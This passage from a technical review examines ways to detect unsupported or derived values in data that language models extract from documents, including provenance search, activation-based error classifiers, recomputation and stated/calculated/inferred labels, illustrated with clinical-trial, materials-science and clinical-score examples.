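When the extracting model is good, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. About 95% of the values from o4-mini, the best model tested, had support. Suppose one in five values in the test was unsupported, so the 7 false alarms came from 400 supported values. At that rate, among 1,000 values from o4-mini, the scorer would catch 43 of the 50 unsupported ones and wrongly flag 16 or 17 of the other 950. More than a quarter of its flags would be false alarms.

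SafePassage also rejects a correct value if the model chose a bad quote for it. One model entered "Canada" as a location and quoted "refugee protection division". The country is very likely right for a Canadian refugee decision, and other words in the document probably support it, but the scorer checks the value against only the quote.

The refugee data contain few calculated values, since the fields cover dates, places, organizations, judges and types of hearing. GPT-4.1's scoring instructions include three worked examples: a reformatted date, a claimant the model had labelled as a judge, and a value without a quote. None involves arithmetic, so the results don't show whether any of these scorers would accept a calculated value such as 122.

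The extraction prompt would make that harder because it calls for quotes of the value "plus one or two neighboring words". A quote such as "the rest to placebo" can't support 122. The scorer would need the whole sentence, which contains both 240 and 118. For 79 completers, it would need text from two sentences.

### Recomputing a value from quoted inputs

A recomputation check asks the model for a formula and a quote for each input. For the placebo group, the model would return 122, the formula 240 − 118, and a quote containing both numbers. Software can then find the two numbers and do the subtraction. It would reject the mean age of 54 because the model has no inputs to quote.

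The number of dropouts, 39, is harder to exclude because the arithmetic behind it is correct. The software has to reject "about a third" as an exact input, but a simple program that looks for numbers and fractions might ignore the word "about". If the program accepted 39, it would also accept 79, which depends on it.

Some systems check the fields against one another instead. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* describes one that tests whether the lines of an invoice add up to the subtotal and whether the invoice date comes before the due date. These checks can catch a misread digit that looks plausible, but they detect only inconsistency, and unsupported values can be consistent. In the trial record, 39 dropouts and 79 completers add up to the 118 patients in the drug group, so each number seems to confirm the other. The invented deduction in the *LAVA* case would also pass, because it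 made the document's figures match its total.

Ordinary software is a safer choice than a language model for the arithmetic. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks*, changed one number in each of 5,000 passages and asked models whether the number was wrong. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Llama 3 model flagged correct numbers as wrong more often than people did, and did especially poorly when finding the error required calculation. Current models are far better at mathematics, but a program needs very little computing power to subtract and gets the same result every time.

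Few published studies test recomputation on extracted data. The satellite results suggest that the software would sometimes reject a correct calculation, because if models often leave part of the evidence out of a single quote, they will sometimes leave out an input.

### Finding the sentences that reproduce an answer

Instead of asking a model for its evidence, researchers can test which sentences its answer depends on. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, do this with a program called BLIP. Let *L*(*T*, *Q*) be the answer that model *L* gives to question *Q* about document *T*. BLIP looks for a set of sentences *P* from *T* that meets two conditions:

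$$L(P,Q)\equiv L(T,Q)$$

$$L(P\setminus\{s\},Q)\not\equiv L(T,Q)\quad\text{for every sentence } s \text{ in } P$$

The same model must give an equivalent answer from the sentences in *P* alone, and removing any one of them must change that answer. To avoid testing every combination of sentences, BLIP splits the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It finds a small group of top-ranked blocks that produces an equivalent answer, then deletes sentences from that group for as long as the answer remains equivalent.

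Models often fail to identify these sentences themselves. When the researchers asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, the listed sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. BLIP's passages always reproduce the answer, because the program tests them before returning them. On five sets of questions about documents, the passages averaged 3 to 11% of the text, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

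BLIP guarantees that the passage it finds reproduces the model's answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the model misreads a document, BLIP finds a passage that leads the model to the same misreading. Even a correct answer can come with the wrong passage. In one example, the question is when a paper was published, and one passage that yields the right year is a reference to a different paper. Similarly, if the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a passage that contains only the 3 can reproduce the answer without being the evidence for it.

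BLIP deletes nothing, so it can't remove a correct value, but a person has to read each passage. Eight people in a user study rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary relevance search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time.

For the 39 dropouts, BLIP would probably return the sentence with the 118 and the sentence with "about a third", and a reader would see that the paper gives no exact count. For the mean age of 54, it might return only the sentence about HbA1c, which shows that this is a diabetes trial, or no sentences. A passage with no information about age would be a strong sign that the model guessed. Lin and colleagues designed BLIP to help people verify answers, and their experiments don't test whether it can detect unsupported values automatically.

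### Repeated runs and stated confidence

Developers can also run the extraction several times and trust the values that stay the same, or ask the model how confident it is. Both methods are easy to add, but neither checks the values against the document, and both have worked poorly on extraction tasks.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tested how well agreement between repeated runs and the model's own confidence separated correct values from wrong ones in financial documents. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These two signals scored 0.54 to 0.74, and repeated runs did no better than a single call. Many errors were systematic, so the model returned the same wrong value each time. When the researchers added evidence from the scanned text, the page layout and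 validation rules, the score rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. The highest scores came from artificial invoices with clean layouts.

Stated confidence scored a similar 0.692 in *Beyond Logprobs* (2026). The paper also explains that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are a poor guide, because if scanning software misreads a digit, the model can copy the wrong digit with near certainty. The probability reflects how sure the model is of the next token, and the model can't detect the scanning error. The paper's system therefore compares two extraction calls, built differently in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes.

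Repeated runs would probably not reveal the estimate in the trial record. A third of 118 rounds to 39, so a model that makes this estimate once is likely to make it again. The mean age might also stay the same, since Parikh found that asking for JSON makes a model's most common answer even more common.

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) proposes giving a number "high" confidence only if every run returns it, the source clearly ties it to the right patients, and it required no calculation or inference. Under this rule, 122 could never get high confidence, however many runs agreed. Readers would still see the value, with a lower confidence rating as a warning, but this works only if the system recognizes that the value was calculated.

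### ReDD: detecting errors from a model's activations

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDD, a system that looks for signs of error inside the language model. As the model writes a value, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. ReDD trains a small classifier for each layer to predict from these numbers whether the value is wrong. Training takes 50 values labelled by people or by a committee of stronger models.

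The classifiers often disagree, so ReDD combines their scores using a method Chao and colleagues call SCAPE. It uses another 150 labelled values to find which patterns of scores go with correct and incorrect values. It then accepts a new value only if its scores fit the pattern for correct values and not the pattern for incorrect ones, and flags the rest for review. A second version, SCAPE-Hyb, also considers how strongly the classifiers disagree.

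They compared both versions against repeated sampling and stated confidence, using the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows results for Spider, a set of documents that GPT-5 wrote from database tables, and for CUAD, a set of real legal contracts. Accuracy is the share of values that are correct after the flagged ones are reviewed.

| Filter | Accuracy, Spider | Correct values flagged, Spider | Accuracy, CUAD | Correct values flagged, CUAD |
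|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | – | 81.3% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 94.7% | 5.0% | 82.1% | 7.5% |
| Stated confidence | 95.6% | 5.1% | 86.3% | 8.1% |
| SCAPE | 98.8% | 6.3% | 92.4% | 11.4% |
| SCAPE-Hyb | 99.0% | 4.5% | 97.9% | 7.2% |

Of 1,000 Spider values, 62 would be wrong before any review. With repeated sampling, reviewers would look at about 47 correct values and fix only 9 errors. With SCAPE-Hyb, they would look at about 42 correct values and fix 52 errors, leaving 10.

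Finding the last few errors takes much more work. On Spider, the strictest setting reached 99.8% accuracy but sent 31% of the values to review. The paper's counts of false alarms at different settings are inconsistent with the shares of values it reports as sent to review, so the exact amount of extra work is unclear.

#### What ReDD guarantees

SCAPE comes with a statistical guarantee. For each value, it produces a set $\hat{y}$ that can contain the label "correct", the label "wrong", or both. If *y* is the true label and the user chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, then

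$$P(y\in\hat{y})\geq 1-\alpha$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.15, which gives a guarantee of 85%. The guarantee holds only if the labelled values and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have come in any order from the same source. A batch of documents in a new layout could break this condition.

Chao and colleagues present the guarantee as applying to wrong values, but the calibration they describe pools correct and wrong values, so it ensures only an average over both. For example, if 94 of 100 values are correct, a filter that labels every value "correct" is right 94% of the time and meets the 85% guarantee without catching any errors. SCAPE's measured results are much better than that, and they are a better reason to use it than the guarantee.

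BLIP's guarantee covers one answer and the sentences that reproduce it, but doesn't cover error rates. Wesslund and colleagues' combination of pattern matching and a judge has no guarantee, only a measured rate that depends on the judge. ReDD and BLIP could be used together, with ReDD choosing which values a person should review and BLIP finding the sentences for them to read. BLIP works with any model, but ReDD needs access to hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide.

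#### Blank fields and derived values

ReDD's accuracy measure covers only values that exist in the reference tables and counts how many the system got wrong or missed. A value that the model added where the reference is blank doesn't count as an error. The experiments therefore show that ReDD can find wrong values, but they don't measure how well it detects values that the document never gave.

How ReDD would treat a calculated value depends on the people or models that label its training data. If they mark 122 as correct because it follows from the passage, the classifiers should learn to accept such values. If they apply strict grounding and mark it as an error, the classifiers have to learn to distinguish numbers the model read from numbers it calculated. A hidden state might contain that information, but Chao and colleagues trained their classifiers only to separate right values from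 wrong ones.

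## Trials of methods that label stated, calculated and unknown values

Checking software usually has to accept or reject each value. A record can instead keep a derived value and show how the extractor obtained it. People who pool the results of medical trials have long done this, because trial reports often leave out a number needed for the pooling.

### How reviewers supply a missing standard deviation

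To combine average results from several trials, a reviewer usually needs the standard deviation in each group, which measures how widely patients' results spread around the mean. Many reports give only a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Cochrane's *Analysing continuous data* (2021), a handout from an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence, gives a formula for large samples:

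$$SD=\sqrt{N}\times\frac{\text{upper}-\text{lower}}{3.92}$$

Here *N* is the number of patients in the group. In a large sample, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors, and each standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For 100 patients and an interval of 4.0 to 6.0,

$$SD=\sqrt{100}\times\frac{6.0-4.0}{3.92}\approx 5.1$$

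The 5.1 is a calculated value, and its accuracy depends on the handout's assumptions that there are more than 100 patients and that the interval is symmetrical about the mean. *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, adds a caution for groups of fewer than 60. With 25 patients, the divisor should be about 4.13, so using 3.92 would make the standard deviation about 5% too large.

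The interval also has to be for the mean of a single group. If someone enters the interval for the difference between two groups, the formula still produces a believable but wrong standard deviation. Because of rounding, an interval printed as 4.0 to 6.0 could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1 wide, which puts the standard deviation between about 4.8 and 5.4.

A later reader therefore needs the interval, the group size and the formula as well as the 5.1, and careful reviewers note them beside it. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) treat such calculations as a normal part of reviewing and ask reviewers to archive their data in a form others can use.

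*Data collection form*, a template for reviews of randomized trials, tells reviewers to write "unclear" or "not described" when information is missing, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the report for a field the reviewer forgot. A null from a language model doesn't show whether the value is missing from the paper or the model overlooked the right table.

### Direct, calculated or read from a figure

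The materials workflow in *From Papers to Property Tables* gives a language model much the same task. It collects data on spall strength, the tension at which a metal tears apart internally after a shock. In a typical experiment, called a shot, a gun fires a plate at a metal sample. Gemini 3 Pro read 30 papers and filled in as many as 37 fields for each shot.

The model had to look for each field's value in the text and tables first. If the value wasn't there, the model had to calculate it from other reported quantities, using equations in the prompt. It could read the value off a graph only if that failed too. It tagged each value with the method it had used. The researchers compared 11,967 values with a reference they had compiled by hand, and counted a number as correct if it was within 0.5% of the reference value. They also ran the same prompt on Claude Opus 4.5 and measured how often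 the two models agreed.

| Label | Values checked | Accuracy | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9,835 | 94.93% | 89.26% |
| Calculated | 1,918 | 92.04% | 85.54% |
| Read from a figure | 214 | 83.49% | 47.75% |

The paper gives the first two counts, and the third is the total minus those two. About one in six values was calculated. The tags allow the kind of count that was missing from Sundaram and colleagues' alloy audit. They also show that the calculated values were only about three percentage points less accurate than the direct ones.

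In one evidence log, the model calculates the bulk modulus, *B*, from a density of 10,472 kg/m³ and a sound speed of 3,140 m/s:

$$B=\rho_0 c_b^2=10{,}472\times 3{,}140^2\approx 1.03\times10^{11}\text{ Pa}=103\text{ GPa}$$

Anyone can redo this multiplication, but readers have to find the inputs in the paper to confirm them, because the printed log lists no table or page for them. The log for a direct value does list the table column.

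A rule in the prompt, called "mandatory backtracking", required the model to derive a missing quantity rather than leave the field blank whenever the paper gave the necessary inputs. The same prompt prohibited it from inventing data. For a paper that reported a strain rate for only three of its ten shots, the model entered those three and put a dash for the other seven.

The models' results still varied under a mandatory rule. For one paper, Gemini calculated a velocity that Claude left out. For another, the prompt had no equation for strain rate, and Gemini used one it found in the paper. That was sensible, but it means a value labeled "calculated" may come from an equation the researchers hadn't checked in advance, which a reader could discover only from the log.

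A value can also be correctly labelled as calculated and still be wrong because one of its inputs was wrong. For one aluminium alloy experiment, the model calculated the stress at which the shocked metal starts to deform permanently, which is half the density times the sound speed times a measured surface velocity. The paper's table gives 54 m/s for that velocity, but the model read 48 m/s from a graph. The wrong velocity gives a stress of about 0.41 GPa instead of about 0.46. The arithmetic was correct, but one input came from reading a graph, the least reliable of the three methods, and a label for the result alone doesn't show that.

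The accuracy figures describe the values and not the labels. The paper doesn't report how often Gemini marked a calculated value as direct, or the reverse. One of its own examples suggests that such mistakes happen. It describes a plate velocity as a calculated value even though the source reported it, as 594 m/s, and the model entered 590. (The paper calls this error of 0.67% acceptable, although its limit is 0.5%.)

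### Present, absent and unknown

*Unknown is not normal* tests a different set of labels on scores that doctors use to sort emergency patients by risk. For every input to a score, a language model labels the finding as present, explicitly ruled out by the note, or unknown. The first two labels need an exact quote, and if the quote isn't in the note, software changes the label to unknown. Ordinary code does all the arithmetic, converting the units and working out which scores are still possible.

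For a score that simply adds up points, let *s* be the points from documented findings, and let each unknown input *i* be worth between $a_i$ and $b_i$ points. The final score must then lie in the range

$$\left[\,s+\sum_i a_i,\;\; s+\sum_i b_i\,\right]$$

On the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a patient has 2 documented points and nobody has recorded troponin, a blood protein that rises when heart muscle is damaged. Troponin is worth 0 to 2 points, so the total could be 2 to 4 and the risk could be low or moderate. The code therefore prompts the doctor for the result. It doesn't do so for a patient with 0 documented points, who would be at low risk whatever the troponin result.

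The study compared this policy with three others on 1,200 cases and six scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for the first three policies in the table. For the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5 itself read the note, asked questions and decided on the answer. Another program played the doctor, and in the noisy version it sometimes couldn't answer or gave a wrong answer.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per case | Risk category too low | Accuracy, noisy doctor | Risk category too low, noisy doctor |
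|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every unknown | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Treat unknown as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 handles everything | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |

Treating missing findings as normal lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. With the noisy doctor, however, this policy had the highest accuracy, because the study counts an abstention as a wrong answer and a policy that assumes normal results rarely abstains. Its errors were still much more dangerous, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the wrong policy.

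The 8.5% measures the harm of treating unknown values as normal, a convention that a widely used benchmark of medical calculations also follows. Haiku labelled the inputs the same way under both policies, and the study's code then changed "unknown" to "normal". The figure therefore doesn't show how often a language model itself assumes an unmentioned finding is normal.

The notes were also synthetic. Another Claude model wrote them from fact sheets, with an average of about 1.7 inputs per case deliberately left out. The number of errors caused by treating unknown values as normal depends heavily on how many inputs are missing. In a separate run with perfect extraction, this method gave the right category in 96.4% of cases when 10% of inputs were missing, 89.9% at 30% and 82.4% at 50%.

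Haiku rarely marked an undocumented input as absent. It did so 0.022 times per case, or for a little over 1% of the inputs that the notes left out. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model running on a laptop, made a safer kind of mistake. It labelled as unknown 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out, so the code could ask about them.

Real documents omit more of the necessary facts. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts determined the risk category only 52% of the time, and only 13% for the HEART score. For the rest, a system that leaves missing values unknown has to ask someone or give no answer. When the code instead assumed missing findings were normal, it got the category right in 69% of all the reports, and in 22% for HEART.

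None of the three labels marks a finding as inferred. Some notes indicated a disease only by naming a drug that treats it, and the scorer accepted both "present" and "unknown" for these. That is a fair way to avoid disputes over borderline cases, but it means the study can't show whether a model would report that it had inferred diabetes from a prescription.

### Leaving the calculation to software

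Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, also do the arithmetic outside the model. Their system reads invoices and receipts into a schema of 53 fields. They instruct the model to copy only what appears word for word and not to infer anything. The resulting first record is the explicit output.

Ordinary software then converts the text to numbers and fills in any fields it can calculate from them. If a receipt gives a net total of 200.00 and a tax rate of 10%, the software fills in a tax of 20.00 and a gross total of 220.00. It repeats this until it can't fill any more fields, and the result is the implicit output. Comparing the two outputs shows which fields the model filled and which the software calculated, so the method doesn't rely on the model to label its calculations.

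The separation is incomplete. The prompt also tells the model to infer that amounts include tax if the receipt doesn't mention tax, and the software fills some missing fields with defaults, such as a commission of 0. A commission of 0 is nearly always right for a shop receipt, but the same kind of assumption put patients in the wrong risk category.

The model also didn't always copy values as instructed. Hemmer and colleagues searched the scanned text for each value. On one set of receipts, 59% of the records from Ministral 8B failed this check, which suggests that each contained at least one value that wasn't in the text in that form. Some of these values could be long item names that the scanner had broken up. Ministral received only the text, so it can't have used the image to correct scanning errors.

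The software also checks whether the amounts are consistent, but records can pass these checks and still contain errors. On a cleaner set of receipts, 44% of the records from Pixtral 12B passed all the checks. The passing records had an average F1 of only 74.0, compared with 69.0 for all the records, and only 4.5% of the passing records had every field right. Hemmer and colleagues explain that a model may extract only the individual items. The software then calculates the totals from those items, so the totals agree with them even if the model missed an item.

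The checks worked much better for a copy of Ministral that the researchers had trained on correct records. On the same receipts, 85% of its records passed, with an F1 of 98.1, and 83.5% of those had no errors. The scores are based on the completed records, so they don't show the accuracy of the calculated fields separately.

### Do models label their own values correctly?

Software can record which values it has calculated, but a model that labels its own output has to infer where each value came from, so the label is another field that it can get wrong.

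*Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for filling tables that tells the model to use a related value when the text has no direct match, and to mark it "[INFERRED]". But the same prompt tells the model to link items without any additional inference, and later forbids all computation and reasoning, so a model can't follow all of the instructions. Liang and colleagues judge a table by whether it leads to the right answer to a question, so a table with an unmarked inferred value would pass if the answer was right.

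The *AtlasNLP* survey offers better evidence because its researchers audited the labels. The survey aimed to identify which country each language dataset represents. People checked 400 records from the first round of extraction and found the wrong country in 187. One record gave the United States for a dataset whose creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers. The prompt included a "Not stated" option and required quotes, but neither prevented this.

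The researchers then rewrote the rules and processed every paper again. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, collected the evidence for each country. A separate call to the same model labelled the country as explicit, inferred or unsupported, without seeing the original answer. The researchers used the 400 audited records to test the new labels:

| Human judgment | Records | Outcome with the new labels |
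|---|---|---|
| Original country was wrong | 187 | 177 no longer listed as explicit |
| Country was inferred, not explicit | 85 | 83 not labelled explicit |
| Paper supported no country | 98 | 97 left blank |

These results are encouraging. In the second row, which is the most relevant to the question, only two of 85 inferred countries were labelled explicit. However, the researchers had used these 400 records to tighten the rules, so the labels may be less accurate on new papers. The other 83 countries weren't necessarily labelled "inferred", because "not labelled explicit" also includes records that the system left blank. The model, the rules and the number of steps all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the improvement.

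Comparison with a separate, human-curated collection avoids the first problem. When the system labelled a country as explicit, the collection supported it 94.7% of the time. But the labels were reliable partly because the system left many fields blank. It gave an explicit country for only 87 of the 181 datasets that had one in the collection.

*TASCopilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists who do neutron scattering experiments, reports a less favourable result. The model that extracted the values then judged whether the passage stored with each value supported it. It flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct ones, so it missed more than half of the errors, and nearly half of its flags were false alarms. The paper recommends using the judgments only to decide what to review first.

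Neither test has a model label each value in its own record as read, calculated or inferred. No published study appears to compare such labels with human labels for the same values. The audit of a small model on simulation papers shows that mislabelling occurs, but the rate in larger models is unknown.

Developers can rely less on these labels by adding simple rules. If the model labels a value "stated", software can require the value to appear in the quote. If the label is "calculated", software can require a formula and a quote for each input. These rules would reject "stated" as the label for 39 dropouts, because the trial passage doesn't contain that number. Software helps least in separating stated values from inferred ones. For example, the model could still label the trial length of 12 weeks "stated", because the passage contains "week 12".

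### The trial passage as a labelled record

A labelled record of the diabetes trial could look like this:

| Field | Value | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 240 | stated | "enrolled 240 patients" |
| Drug group | 118 | stated | "assigned 118 to the drug" |
| Placebo group | 122 | calculated | 240 − 118 |
| HbA1c change, drug group | −0.8 points | calculated | 7.6 − 8.4 |
| Drug-group dropouts | 39 (36 to 42) | estimated | "about a third" of 118 |
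| Drug-group completers | 79 (76 to 82) | estimated | 118 − 39 |
| Trial length | 12 weeks | inferred | "By week 12" |
| Mean age | null | unknown | not in the passage |

The record labels the number of completers as estimated because a value's label should never be stronger than the label of its weakest input. Under this rule, the aluminium stress of 0.41 GPa would have been labelled as read from a figure, and a reviewer might have looked at the graph again.

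The ranges keep a later user from treating 39 as an exact count. The HbA1c change is also slightly uncertain because 8.4% and 7.6% are rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

Users who accept different kinds of values can all use this record. Someone who accepts only stated values keeps the first two rows and gets an F1 of 1.00 under strict grounding, compared with 0.40 for the unlabelled record. Someone who also accepts sound calculations keeps four rows and gets 1.00 against a reference that includes those calculations. These scores assume that every label is right. If the 39 were wrongly labelled "stated", even users who accept only stated values would keep it, and they would have more reason to trust it than if the record had no labels.

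The labelled record leaves only the mean age empty. Adding a label such as "guess" to 54 would be honest, but readers would learn nothing about this trial from the number.

### Keeping derived values or leaving blanks

Some databases are stricter and store only values that appear in the source. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a type of solar cell. Software searches each paper for every number the model extracts and deletes those it can't find. It allows for differences in format, so 0.548 volts matches "548" in a paper that uses millivolts. It also accepts 21.3% if the paper contains only "21%", which would let an invented decimal through.

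This database does calculate one quantity, but only as a check. A cell's efficiency under standard light follows from its current density, voltage and fill factor (a measure of how close the cell comes to its ideal power):

$$\text{efficiency (\%)}=\frac{J_{sc}\times V_{oc}\times FF}{100}$$

With a current density of 25 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.1 V and a fill factor of 80%, the efficiency is 22%. If the reported efficiency differs from the calculated one by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software discards the entry. It doesn't use the formula to fill in an efficiency that a paper omits. Users lose little here, because they can calculate the efficiency later from the three inputs in the record.

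The same policy would do more harm in the shock-physics data. Deleting the calculated values would have left the 1,918 fields blank. Since 92% of those values were right, this would have removed about 1,765 correct values along with about 153 wrong ones. A user could recover some of the deleted values from the densities and sound speeds in the record, but would need to know the equations, and the strain rates depended on an equation in one of the papers.

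Rovai (2026), in *Comparability in the public olfactory record*, argues for keeping such values and labelling them. He used text patterns, not a language model, to recover laboratory settings from written descriptions. None of the 355 studies in one database had the oven temperature programme in a structured field, but 279 described it in prose, and he recovered it for 206. Each value carries a grade for how well he verified it, a date, the name of the program that produced it, and the sentence it came from. He warns that without these labels, users will treat the weakest values as if they were the strongest.

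His audits also show how far to trust the grades. He checked small random samples against the source sentences, and in the last sample 10 of 14 temperature programmes were correct. In one of the errors, the extractor had misread "the total run time was 50 min" as an instruction to hold the oven at its final temperature for 50 minutes. Another extractor got only 4 of 12 right. Its derived values were too unreliable to publish under any label, so he removed them all.

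Because the *AtlasNLP* data label inferred countries separately from explicit ones, the researchers could test whether their conclusions depended on the inferences. Adding inferred countries raised the number of datasets with a known country from 2,447 to 3,506. Agreement with the human-curated collection hardly changed, at 94.0% compared with 94.7%. The researchers based their main results on explicit countries, then repeated key analyses with the inferred ones included. The share of country and task combinations without any dataset fell only from 79.2% to 75.0%, so their conclusion that coverage is very uneven doesn't depend on the inferences.

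Calculated values are the easiest to justify keeping, especially when the model quotes the inputs and software does the arithmetic. Labeling estimated and inferred values correctly depends on the model recognizing that it estimated or inferred them, and researchers have barely tested whether it can. A database that keeps these values should store them in a separate column from stated values, because people often drop the labels when they export a table, and an estimate in the main column would then look like a stated value.
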